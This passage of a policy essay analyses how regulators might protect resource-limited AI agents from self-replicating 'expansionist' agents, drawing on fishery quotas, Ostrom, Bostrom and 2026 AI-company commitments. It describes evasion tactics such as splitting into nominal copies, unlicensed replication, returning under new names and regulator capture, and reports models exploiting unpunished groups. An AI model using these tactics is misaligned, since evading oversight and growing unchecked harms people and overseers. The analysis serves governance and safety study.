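At 40 per cent detection, the ratio still rises by a fifth each round if the regulator takes all the reinvestment it detects, as in the earlier inspection example. To stop the rise, the regulator would need a penalty of 125 per cent of reinvestment, which it could collect only if the agent or its owner had other assets.

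These rates apply to everything an expansionist reinvests. A levy at the same rate on both types would leave the ratio doubling as before. A regulator might instead charge only the half of the expansionist's reinvestment that exceeds what a bounded agent reinvests. At 80 per cent detection, the rate on that half would have to be 125 per cent.

The regulator can detect fewer expansionists if it gives the money it confiscates to bounded agents and they reinvest it. Suppose it detects 40 per cent of expansionists and takes everything they would have reinvested. When expansionists are rare, this raises little money for bounded agents, so expansionists spread. When expansionists make up 20 per cent of the population, each keeps an average of 0.6 units to reinvest. Each bounded agent has 0.5 units of its own and receives another 0.1, so both types grow equally fast. Above 20 per cent, bounded agents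 grow faster. The population therefore settles at one expansionist for every four bounded agents. In ecological terms, the payments create a niche difference, because they reduce expansionists' relative growth more as expansionists become common.

However, the regulator has to know whom to pay. If undetected expansionists also collected an equal share of the money, they would settle at half the population. And if bounded agents then reinvested only half of what they received, as they do with their other income, expansionists would displace them completely.

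### Caps, copying licences and reserved tasks

A cap can apply to each owner or to expansionists as a group. If no owner may hold more than 1 per cent of the servers, at least 100 owners will share them, but all of those owners could run expansionists. If expansionists as a group may hold at most 70 of 100 servers, 30 are left for bounded agents, however many owners there are.

Copying licences limit reproduction directly. An agent would need a licence to start a copy, and server companies could refuse to run unlicensed copies. But if the licences expire every round and each type wins new ones in proportion to its bids, they don't protect bounded agents. Expansionists can bid twice as much, so they again go from 1 per cent to a majority in seven rounds. To protect bounded agents, the regulator would have to reserve some licences for them.

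Müller and colleagues warned that imperfect control over reproduction favours whatever escapes it. Suppose licences hold the legal population at 99 agents, but one unlicensed agent and its copies double in number every round on servers that nobody checks. After seven rounds there are 128 of them. To stop that growth, authorities have to shut down at least half of them every round. Licences also limit only the number of copies, so a licensed agent could still use a hundred times as much computing power as before.

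The city could instead reserve tasks, for instance by allowing only agents with fixed computing budgets to keep small shops' accounts. It would then have to inspect only the agents that do this work. Shops might pay more or get worse service, though, and an expansionist could evade the rule by selling bookkeeping as part of "business advice".

| Rule | What the regulator has to observe | How bounded agents could still lose their place |
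|---|---|---|
| Cap on expansionists as a group | Who controls each server | Expansionists rent servers through other owners |
| Levy on expansionist growth | How much each agent reinvests | Too many expansionists go undetected |
| Licences to copy | Every server on which a copy could run | Expansionists buy the licences |
| Reserved tasks | The agents that do the reserved work | Customers stop needing the tasks |

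All four rules work better if the law defines a bounded agent by something inspectors can see. A fixed limit on computing power, which the server company enforces, is easier to verify than the agent's goals.

### The Alaska halibut and sablefish quotas

Fishery regulators have tested several of these rules on people. Before 1995, boats off Alaska raced for halibut and sablefish. Since then, regulators have divided each year's total allowable catch among the holders of quota share, a tradable right to a percentage of that catch. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program in Alaska*, the first holders were people who had owned or leased boats with legal catches between 1988 and 1990.

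The designers wanted fewer boats but feared that a few owners would take over. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota* (2016) describes the protections they added:

- One holder may own at most 0.5 per cent of the halibut quota in the Gulf of Alaska, or 1 per cent of all sablefish quota.
- One boat may land at most 0.5 per cent of the year's halibut or 1 per cent of its sablefish.
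- Small allocations, worth up to 20,000 pounds of fish in 1994, form blocks that nobody may split when selling, and each person may hold only a few blocks.
- Quota belongs to a class of boat, mostly defined by length, and holders may not sell it to another class.
- Owners of most quota must be on board when the fish are caught, though many of the first holders may hire a skipper instead.

Ownership still became more concentrated. NOAA Fisheries' *Changes in Halibut QS Holdings between Initial Issuance and Currently Issued* counts the holders of both kinds of quota at first issue and at the end of 2024. The boat figures come from the review, which compares 2014 with the 1992–1994 average.

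| | Before or at the start | Latest count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halibut quota holders | 4,831 | 2,223 | −54% |
| Sablefish quota holders | 1,055 | 810 | −23% |
| Active halibut boats | 3,350 | 920 | −73% |
| Active sablefish boats | 962 | 315 | −67% |

In the area with the most halibut quota, the number of holders fell from 3,067 to 1,259 by 2015. The amount of quota hardly changed, so the average holding rose by 143 per cent. The median holding rose to more than five times its original size. Many first holders sold because they had received too little quota to make a fishing trip worthwhile.

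The ownership caps probably did little to slow this. Only 9 of the 2,208 halibut holders in the Gulf were within 10 per cent of the cap in 2015, and 13 of the 819 sablefish holders were near or above theirs. With a cap of 0.5 per cent, as few as 200 people could own all the Gulf halibut quota. The block rules probably stopped people from buying more quota before they reached the caps. The counts of holders near the caps leave out quota that people held through subsidiaries and partnerships, so more owners may have been close to a cap.

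The ban on sales between boat classes seems to have worked better. Quota for larger boats usually sold for more, which suggests that their owners would have bought quota from small boats if allowed. By 2015, each class still held roughly the share it had received at the start. But between 1995 and 2014, the number of active halibut boats up to 35 feet long fell by 60 per cent, and the number over 60 feet fell by about as much.

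A similar rule could keep 30 servers for bounded agents while most of the original bounded agents disappeared. That would satisfy someone who wants bounded agents to remain common, but not the shop whose agent lost its place.

The North Pacific Fishery Management Council could not say how far ownership would have concentrated without these protections, because that would have required modelling the fishery without them. It did report an estimate that the protections, by restricting trading, had reduced the value of the quota by about $117 million for halibut and $39 million for sablefish over the programme's life.

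Exemptions weakened the protections. Ten sablefish holders started above the ownership cap, one with about four times the cap, because the designers let people keep the quota their fishing history had earned them. By 2015, only two were still above it. The permission to hire skippers had a larger effect. It belonged to the first holders personally, so they could buy more quota and have somebody else catch the fish. Between 1995 and 2014, hired skippers' share of the catch limit for ordinary fishing boats rose from 13 to 40 per cent for halibut, and from 13 to 55 per cent for sablefish. A rule in 2014 stopped first holders from buying more quota for hired skippers to fish.

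### What Ostrom's principles explain

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage shared resources such as fisheries, and identified eight features of the ones that last. As Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, lists them, such communities:

1. define who may use the resource and where it ends
2. fit their rules to local conditions
3. let the people under the rules help change them
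4. have monitors who answer to the users
5. punish violations in proportion to their seriousness
6. settle disputes quickly and cheaply
7. have outside authorities that respect their right to govern themselves
8. divide the work among several levels when the resource is part of a larger system

These principles help explain why the catch limits held. Halibut catches sometimes exceeded the limit before 1995, but neither fishery exceeded its limit in the twenty years afterwards. Everyone knew how much fish each holder could take, and officials recorded the landings. An appeals process and the courts settled most disputes over the first allocations within about ten years.

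The principles also point to weaknesses. The smallest allocations did not fit local conditions, because a trip to catch them cost too much. Crew members who had worked in the fishery received no quota unless they had owned or leased a boat, and several thousand crew jobs probably disappeared.

But none of the eight principles limits how much one member may own. A community could follow all of them and protect its fish while one kind of member bought out the others. A niche for bounded agents therefore needs a rule about who holds the resource as well as rules that preserve it.

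Punishments that rise with each violation could also work better for people than for fast-growing agents. In Harré's example, each player in a two-person prisoner's dilemma can cut a year off their jail time by defecting. Each defection after the first brings an extra penalty proportional to the number of earlier defections. If each earlier defection adds 0.4 years, the penalty first exceeds the gain on the fourth defection. This forgives honest mistakes, but in the seven-round example, three unpunished rounds would let expansionists grow from 1 to 8 for every 99 bounded agents.

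Harré argues that agents that look ahead, especially AI systems, would avoid violations early on because they expect later penalties. That is plausible if an agent's record of violations follows it, but an agent that can return under a new name starts with no violations on its record.

Position limits and circuit breakers already restrain trading algorithms. A position limit restricts how much a trader may hold, and a circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices move too far. Harré counts both as examples of Ostrom's sanctions. Neither requires knowing an algorithm's objective. Position limits come closest to an ownership cap for AI agents, though they restrict each trader without reserving a share for small ones.

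### Experiments with rules for AI agents

Most experiments with enforced rules use games in which agents share a resource or contribute to a common fund. In GovSim, a simulation from 2024, language-model agents must limit their catch from a shared fishery or it collapses. *PAVE* (2026) reviews this line of work. Without enforcement, weaker models took too much and destroyed the resource within a few rounds, while only the most capable models preserved it by reasoning alone. Groups with elected leaders had higher welfare and lasted longer than groups without them.

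More capable models do not always cooperate better. *PAVE* describes an experiment in which agents could join either a group that punished free riders or one that did not. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning tended to join the group without punishment and exploit it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated. The experiment appears to be the one in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which studies contributions to a common good. The result suggests that a rule will not restrain the agents it is meant for if they can opt out of it.

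Bounded agents can also restrain themselves too much. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a simulated society in which agents that started out altruistic sometimes harvested so little that they starved, even when resources were plentiful. Smaller models often survived longer when they started out selfish. A cap on expansionist agents would not help bounded agents that failed to use the resources it left them.

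These studies do not show whether agents keep cooperating when enforcement stops. *PAVE* notes that none of the work it reviews withdrew enforcement partway through and checked whether compliance recovered. This matters for a protected niche because an inspector may run out of money or a server company may stop checking licences.

Researchers chose the rules in most of these experiments, but *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets agents write them. After choosing how many fish to catch, the agents discuss possible laws, write them as short computer programs and vote. A law can fine agents for catching too much, move resources between them or expel one from the group. The software tests each proposal before the vote, and laws that pass stay in force in later rounds. Writing laws as programs avoids a problem in the public goods experiment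 described earlier, where agents agreed on automatic deductions that nothing could carry out. But a majority of expansionists could still pass unfair laws, such as one expelling bounded agents.

In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) compared whole systems of government. They modelled seven historical institutions as ways for language-model agents to divide up work. They tested each institution, as well as a single agent, on two sets of tasks with three models.

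The version based on China's Tang dynasty has a reviewer that can send plans back for revision. It scored 88.2 per cent on 23 fairly short tasks with MiniMax M2.5, the best result for that model, but 27.2 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 21.6 per cent with Kimi K2.5. With Kimi, the reviewer rejected some plans 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps before it approved a plan. The version based on the United States government has five review stages and scored between 13 and 51 per cent. On 104 longer tasks, the best and worst systems were 8 to 12 percentage points apart, compared with 57 to 61 points on the short ones.

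Fei and colleagues ran each combination once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They also measured how well agents completed tasks together and did not have bounded and expansionist agents compete. The results still show a danger for any scheme that requires approval before an agent may copy itself. A reviewer that approves nothing stops bounded agents from replacing themselves as well as stopping expansionists from growing. Their software has an option that forces approval after a set number of rejections. That would keep the work moving, but an expansionist could get a licence by applying repeatedly.

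### Fixed compliance costs

Rules can favour expansionists when every agent must use the same amount of resources to comply. Suppose an annual audit uses 5 units of computing power. A bounded agent that produces 20 units and reinvests 10 would lose half its reinvestment. An expansionist that produces 2,000 units would lose a quarter of 1 per cent of its output.

A regulator can avoid this by charging in proportion to size. The Alaska programme recovers its management and enforcement costs through a fee on the value of each holder's catch, capped at 3 per cent. NMFS, the federal agency that collects the fee, set it at 2.4 per cent for 2025. One audit can also cover every copy of an approved design, so if 1,000 shops run the same bookkeeping agent, an audit costing 5 units costs each shop 0.005 units. Shops that let their agents rewrite their own instructions would have to pay for separate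 audits.

A regulator could also exempt small agents from the audit or levy. But this gives large agents a reason to look small.

### Splitting into nominally separate agents

Suppose the regulator exempts agents that reinvest 10 units or less. An expansionist that reinvests 1,000 units can split into 100 agents that reinvest 10 units each and pay nothing. It can evade a cap on each agent in the same way.

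The Alaska programme deals with this by counting quota "individually and collectively", so a holder's total includes a share of the quota held by any company the holder partly owns. A similar rule for AI would add together all the agents that one owner controls. The difficulty would be finding the connections between agents, which are easier to hide than those between fishing companies because an expansionist can give each copy a different name and writing style.

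The law also has to decide what a copy is. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, ran a simulation to show that the same act of copying can have different legal consequences. Sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning software worked for eight customers, who posted 64 route-planning tasks. Only four tasks could run at a time. Gurney and Morstatter tried three rules:

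- Each copy became a new supplier that owned its skills and received its own pay, so there were 40 participants.
- Each copy counted as extra capacity that its original owner licensed out, so there were 24 participants. Temporary programs without accounts did the tasks.
- Each copy became a successor that shared its original's duties but not its money, so there were again 40 participants.

All three systems completed every task in the same way. They differed only in who counted as a participant, who owned the copies, who had duties and who was paid. If every supplier were entitled to one reserved server, the first system's rule would let the original sixteen double their total entitlement by copying themselves. The second system's rule would leave the total unchanged, and so could the third's if successors had to share an entitlement as well as duties.

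The simulation shows that a regulator need not treat every copy as a new individual, but it does not show that agents would obey any of these rules. Gurney and Morstatter say that it has no bearing on incentives or efficiency, and because no task failed, it did not test what happens when a shared duty is not met.

A charge on computing power would make splitting less useful. Suppose 99 shop owners run one server each and one investor runs 101. The regulator charges 1 unit per server and divides the 200 units equally among the 100 owners. Everyone gets back 2 units, but each shop owner pays 1 and the investor pays 101. Spreading the investor's servers over 50 agents wouldn't change these amounts, because the refund goes to people and agents can't copy people. The investor could still pay others to pose as owners, but each would have to be a real person, so this would be slower and easier to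 investigate than creating new accounts.

### Capture of the regulator

Expansionists can also change the rules. They have a strong reason to spend money influencing a regulator that limits their growth, and growth gives them more money to spend. A bounded agent usually has no budget for politics, although its owner might.

The Alaska programme shows how exemptions can help those already in a strong position. The permission to hire skippers benefited the first quota holders and made it harder for newcomers to buy in, yet it took 19 years to stop those holders from buying more quota to fish with hired skippers. The designers also wanted to limit disruption for people who already depended on the fishery, so the exemption does not prove regulatory capture. There can also be pressure both to tighten such rules and to loosen them. One set of amendments proposed by NOAA Fisheries would have tightened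 the criteria for hiring skippers but allowed people to hold more halibut blocks.

One response is to adopt the rules while bounded agents and their owners are still the majority, and to make them hard to change. But making rules hard to change would also have made it hard to correct the exemption for hired skippers. A compromise would be to protect only the reserved share, such as the 30 servers, and let the regulator adjust how that share is measured and enforced. In line with Ostrom's third principle, the owners of bounded agents could have a say in these adjustments, because they are the first to notice when they lose customers through a loophole.

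A regulator funded only by a levy on expansionists would lose money whenever it succeeded in reducing their numbers. A small fee on all agents in proportion to their size, like the one in Alaska, would remove this problem. But if expansionists came to own most of the servers, they would also pay most of the regulator's budget. The group cap of 70 servers would limit their share of the fees to 70 per cent, which is still enough for the regulator to take a threat to leave seriously.

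## Whether competing rule makers can keep their own rules

Expansionists' threat to leave works only if somewhere else will take them in. Suppose two cities have economies of equal size. One reserves servers for bounded agents and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other has no such rule and grows by 5 per cent. After 36 years, the second city's economy would be twice as large as the first's. If AI made both economies grow ten times as fast, the second would be twice as large after about five years.

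The first city may be content to grow slowly. But if its rival can buy its companies or attack its networks, the city council has a reason to drop the rule. A national government could impose the rule on both cities, but national governments also compete, as do the companies that develop AI.

### Bostrom's argument for a single highest power

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, followed this regress to its end. He was concerned about "eudaemonic" agents, which are conscious and enjoy things like humour, love and play for their own sake. Agents that gave these up to work without rest might outgrow the eudaemonic ones, as might agents that handed so much of their thinking to specialised modules that nothing conscious remained. A eudaemonic agent need not be bounded, since it may always want more music, but it has the same disadvantage as a bounded agent that uses half its output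 for its own purpose.

Such an agent can lose in two ways. Its rivals may take its resources until it dies out, or it may keep everything it has while its share of a growing total shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom considers both outcomes disastrous, the second because the rivals use up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. For a bounded agent, the second outcome may be harmless. If the accounting agent keeps its one server while the world's total rises from a hundred servers to a million, it can still balance the books.

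Bostrom considered preventing growth-driven agents from arising at all. But even perfectly copied agents can change as they learn and exchange parts, and some people alive today would already choose to multiply as fast as they could. He therefore preferred to change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing growth-driven agents and subsidising eudaemonic ones. Only agents that threatened to take over the eudaemonic niche would need restraining, and the rest might be useful. His argument about who could do this has four steps:

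1. A local power can tax or ban growth-driven agents within its own territory.
2. Unless these measures happen to maximise its total output, they slow its growth.
3. Rival powers without such measures outgrow it.
4. It dwindles, disappears or gives up the measures.

Foresight can bring the last step forward. A power that expects to fall behind may relax its rules before any rival has overtaken it.

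Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control this kind of evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It has no outside competitors, so it can favour slower-growing agents without falling behind. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an extremely powerful AI, a stable alliance, or even a widespread moral code that included its own enforcement, and it could exist without regulating most areas of life.

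The argument is conditional, since Bostrom does not claim that evolution will go wrong by default. The second step also allows for restraints whose benefits outweigh their burdens. A catch limit preserves fish for the next year, so a country that adopts one may do better than a rival without one. A reserved share of servers could survive for the same reason if it brought the city enough benefits, such as fewer cyberattacks.

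Bostrom also describes a more violent route to safety. In a general war over resources, agents might form alliances and commit to them permanently. Coalitions would bargain for support, so some eudaemonic agents could get good terms from the side that eventually won. If the winners could never change their allegiance, those agents would be safe from then on. Weak growers could gain a protected niche through commitment even if no institution existed beforehand. But the war would be wasteful, agents that joined the losing side might get nothing, and the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton.

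### World government, coordination or defence

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers alternatives to a world government. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers gradually had to move, die or take up farming.

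Three conditions could, in principle, stop such pressure:

- A world government could ban practices that are profitable or militarily useful but have unwanted effects in the long run.
- Strong multilateral coordination could let states or other groups enforce such a ban on each other.
- A strong defensive advantage could let each group ignore its competitors.

Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without any of these. If it could not, the following rule gives a minimum for the chance of such a future:

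P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi does not argue for particular numbers. If the three chances were 70, 60 and 50 per cent, the minimum would be 21 per cent. For the minimum to fall below 1 per cent with three equally likely conditions, each would need nearly an 80 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones failed. The true chance could be higher than the minimum, because a world government might not use its power to restrain competition.

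Bostrom and Assadi disagree less than their terms suggest, because the same stable alliance could count as a singleton for Bostrom and as multilateral coordination for Assadi. The main difference is the third condition, which would let a local power keep its rules without a singleton.

The three conditions also differ in how much of the world they have to cover.

| Condition | Who or what it has to cover | How the protection could end |
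|---|---|---|
| World government | Every place where competitors could grow | The government breaks up |
| Multilateral coordination | Everyone able to do what the agreement forbids | Newcomers gain that ability |
| Defensive advantage | Only the region that wants protection | Attackers develop better methods |

Assadi's examples of coordination show that the area an agreement has to cover can be small. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved one spot over every day. The fishers did their own monitoring. A local agreement was enough because it covered the people who fished there. By contrast, countries had to cooperate worldwide to limit CFCs, industrial gases that damage the ozone layer wherever they are released.

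An agreement on AI agents would resemble the limits on CFCs if agents could spread across borders. Suppose a country with 1 per cent of the world's servers refuses to join, and its expansionists double their holdings relative to everyone else's each year. They would have a majority after seven years, as in the seven-round example. If only a few companies could build such agents, an agreement between those companies might be enough until others learned to build them too.

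Defence can protect a single region without anyone else's consent. Assadi suggests that some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them. But that protection depended on how well other people could navigate, which the islanders could not control. An isolated network might protect bounded agents in a similar way, although it is uncertain whether defence has the advantage over attack when AI agents compete.

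A city could keep 30 servers for bounded agents in an expansionist world without matching its rivals' growth, as long as it could defend the servers and afford to run them. But if it bought its chips and electricity from abroad, expansionists could outbid it for them without attacking it or breaking its rules.

### Agreements between states

States lack a court that can hold them to their promises, which was the problem in Fearon's account of war. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues for countries to deposit money when they sign an environmental treaty and lose it if they break the rules. Deposits could also work for a limit on AI agents. If breaking the limit is worth 24 units to a country and inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of catching it, a deposit of more than 40 units would make the expected penalty larger than the gain. Someone would have to hold the deposits,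 though, and a powerful country might be able to seize its own back.

Countries could also build "treaty bots" together, machines that enforce an agreement automatically, but one side might hide a flaw in the design. In 2015, a programming contest asked entrants to write harmless-looking software for checking whether an object was a nuclear weapon. The winning program secretly changed how much data the check analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a weapon. A country could then have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

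Assadi doubts that AI systems built like today's would be readable enough to coordinate almost perfectly by reading each other's code, as some writers expect advanced systems to do. He thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour openness over deception.

A world government could arise by agreement or by conquest. Conquest would need some large advantage, which faster growth might provide. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 to 15 per cent, and Assadi notes that a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15 per cent to 95. But if restraint slows growth, the country most likely to conquer the rest is one that did not restrain its expansionists, which makes conquest a poor route to a singleton that protects bounded agents.

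### The dangers of restricting competition

Carlsmith would restrict competition to stop locusts, agents that value growth for its own sake. The measures might include a ban on creating such agents and limits on reproduction, military power, technological progress or space settlement. He finds these measures frightening and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

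Carlsmith doubts that restriction is possible. The authorities would need great foresight and control over many kinds of competition, including conflicts among themselves. They would also have to define which agents to restrict. A listener pointed out that the first dangerous agents would probably be only partly locust-like, and Carlsmith agreed that there could be gradual pressure in that direction. A ban limited to complete locusts might therefore come too late, while a wider ban could cover ordinary ambitious companies.

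People who support more control usually imagine the version they would like best, but they may get a different one. Carlsmith's list of bad versions includes totalitarian rule, stagnation, incompetence and uniformity. He also mentions guilds and monopolies, which do poor work and keep out anyone who might do better.

A worldwide tyranny could last longer than earlier ones. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, points out that its rulers would have no freer country to compare themselves with and no rival to overtake them if their economy stagnated. They could make their position safer by avoiding all change. Bostrom also acknowledges that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent. Hanson raises the milder possibility that a world government would slowly decay without competition.

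Whether many governments are safer than one depends partly on whether the damage from a mistake can spread. Suppose ten regions set their own rules, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of making a ruinous mistake. If the damage stays within a region's borders, at least one region will almost certainly escape ruin, whereas an equally fallible world government has a 10 per cent chance of ruining everyone. But if the mistake is to release expansionists that can overrun the other regions, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the ten governments will release them, so a world government is safer.

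Open competition may also turn out better than its critics fear. Even expansionist agents that behave like locusts would need science and intelligence to build spaceships. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether any sufficiently intelligent mind that can reflect on itself would be conscious. A competitive world might also contain many changing ways of life, and cooperation might still be advantageous. Assadi adds that an evolutionary future need not be bad, since competition produced much of what people value today.

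Competition may also be weaker than the models suggest. Assadi points out that countries keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He does not expect competition to stay this weak indefinitely. Technology now changes too fast for selection to spread the best practices of each period, but it may slow down. Incomes are also far above subsistence, but population growth could eventually bring them down.

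Assadi also suspects that trying to prevent an evolutionary future would do little good. If competition is powerful enough to override what people want, they will probably struggle to restrain it with policy.

On balance, Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require considerable restriction, at least on locusts. Bostrom's narrower aim of restraining only the agents that threaten a protected niche would require less power over everyone else. Bounded agents could pursue this aim by enforcing the reservation of 30 servers and leaving expansionists to compete for the other 70.

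### AI companies' promises in 2026

AI companies set rules for their own development while competing with each other. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revised its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits Bostrom's prediction that a power may relax a burdensome restraint before a rival overtakes it. If two leading companies followed the new rule and neither had a significant lead, neither would have to pause, even if both had inadequate safeguards.

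In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Competition can therefore lead companies to adopt a rival's promise as well as to weaken their own. However, giving evaluators access does not by itself slow a company down, so keeping this promise tests a company's restraint less than keeping a pledge to pause would.

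The companies still had to decide what the evaluators could see and publish. Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) and acknowledged that no standards yet existed for access or reporting. No settled way to fund the work existed either, though Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years.

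Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. But on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve the full text.

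Evaluators have since begun work. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November.

Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice of partners in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. One of the partners, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

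These terms let outsiders see where the evidence is incomplete, but they do not oblige OpenAI to act on that evidence. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such evaluations might not achieve much if the findings had little influence on companies' decisions.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is closer to Assadi's idea of coordination, because six competitors made the same commitments. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page that commits the companies to four layers of checks:

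1. internal controls on models during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an external auditor
4. an independent committee of the company's board

The accord is voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to cover the wider AI industry. President Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission is separately investigating several AI companies under existing law. Its chairman has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

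On 3 December, the signatories met officials and agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

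The deadlines make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the accord sets no penalty for missing one. The controls are meant to stop models from behaving dangerously, for instance by breaking into computer systems. They do not limit growth, so an expansionist agent that broke no rules could pass every audit.

### If institutions no longer depend on people

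Even a government with no rivals might stop protecting people if it no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI systems take over these roles, people lose influence, even if no AI tries to seize power. Losses in one area can cause losses in another. For example, companies that earn most of their income from AI might use that income to shape the laws on AI.

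Suppose taxes on wages provide 80 per cent of a government's income. A strike that halves those taxes costs it 40 per cent of its income, so strikers can demand a lot. If taxes on wages provide only 5 per cent, the same strike costs it 2.5 per cent. Shop owners who wanted to keep the 30 reserved servers would also have lost much of their bargaining power, while expansionists and their owners might be paying most of the taxes.

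In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) makes a similar argument about elites. He says governments built welfare states after the Industrial Revolution to prevent socialist revolution. If AI and robots made workers unnecessary for production and military power, the rich would have less reason to support public education or a basic income. Competition between states could make this worse. Carvalho expects governments to exempt AI companies from ordinary rules to keep up with rivals, which would help those companies take over much of the economy.

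Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whose *Power and Progress* (2023) he discusses, expected AI to lower many people's wages but not to eliminate work. In that case, governments would still depend on workers, though less than before.

Carlsmith thinks people could lose their jobs without losing control. He distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, for example, the guard's work serves the parents' values. People could similarly direct AI systems that earn money and defend their interests. He accepts that even perfectly loyal systems might be held back by the values they served.

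This reply also assumes that people keep the property and legal rights they need to direct AI systems. A shop owner whose agent earns her living still depends on a court to uphold her ownership of it. If the government no longer needed her taxes or her labour, it would have less reason to pay for that court.

AI systems might keep institutions working for people. Assadi points out that they need not age or die, and that it may be possible to reset them if their goals drift. People could therefore assign AI officials to protect bounded agents, and the officials might keep doing so long after the government stopped depending on human workers. The same durability would make it hard to correct a mistake in the officials' instructions, or to remove them if expansionists had chosen their goals.
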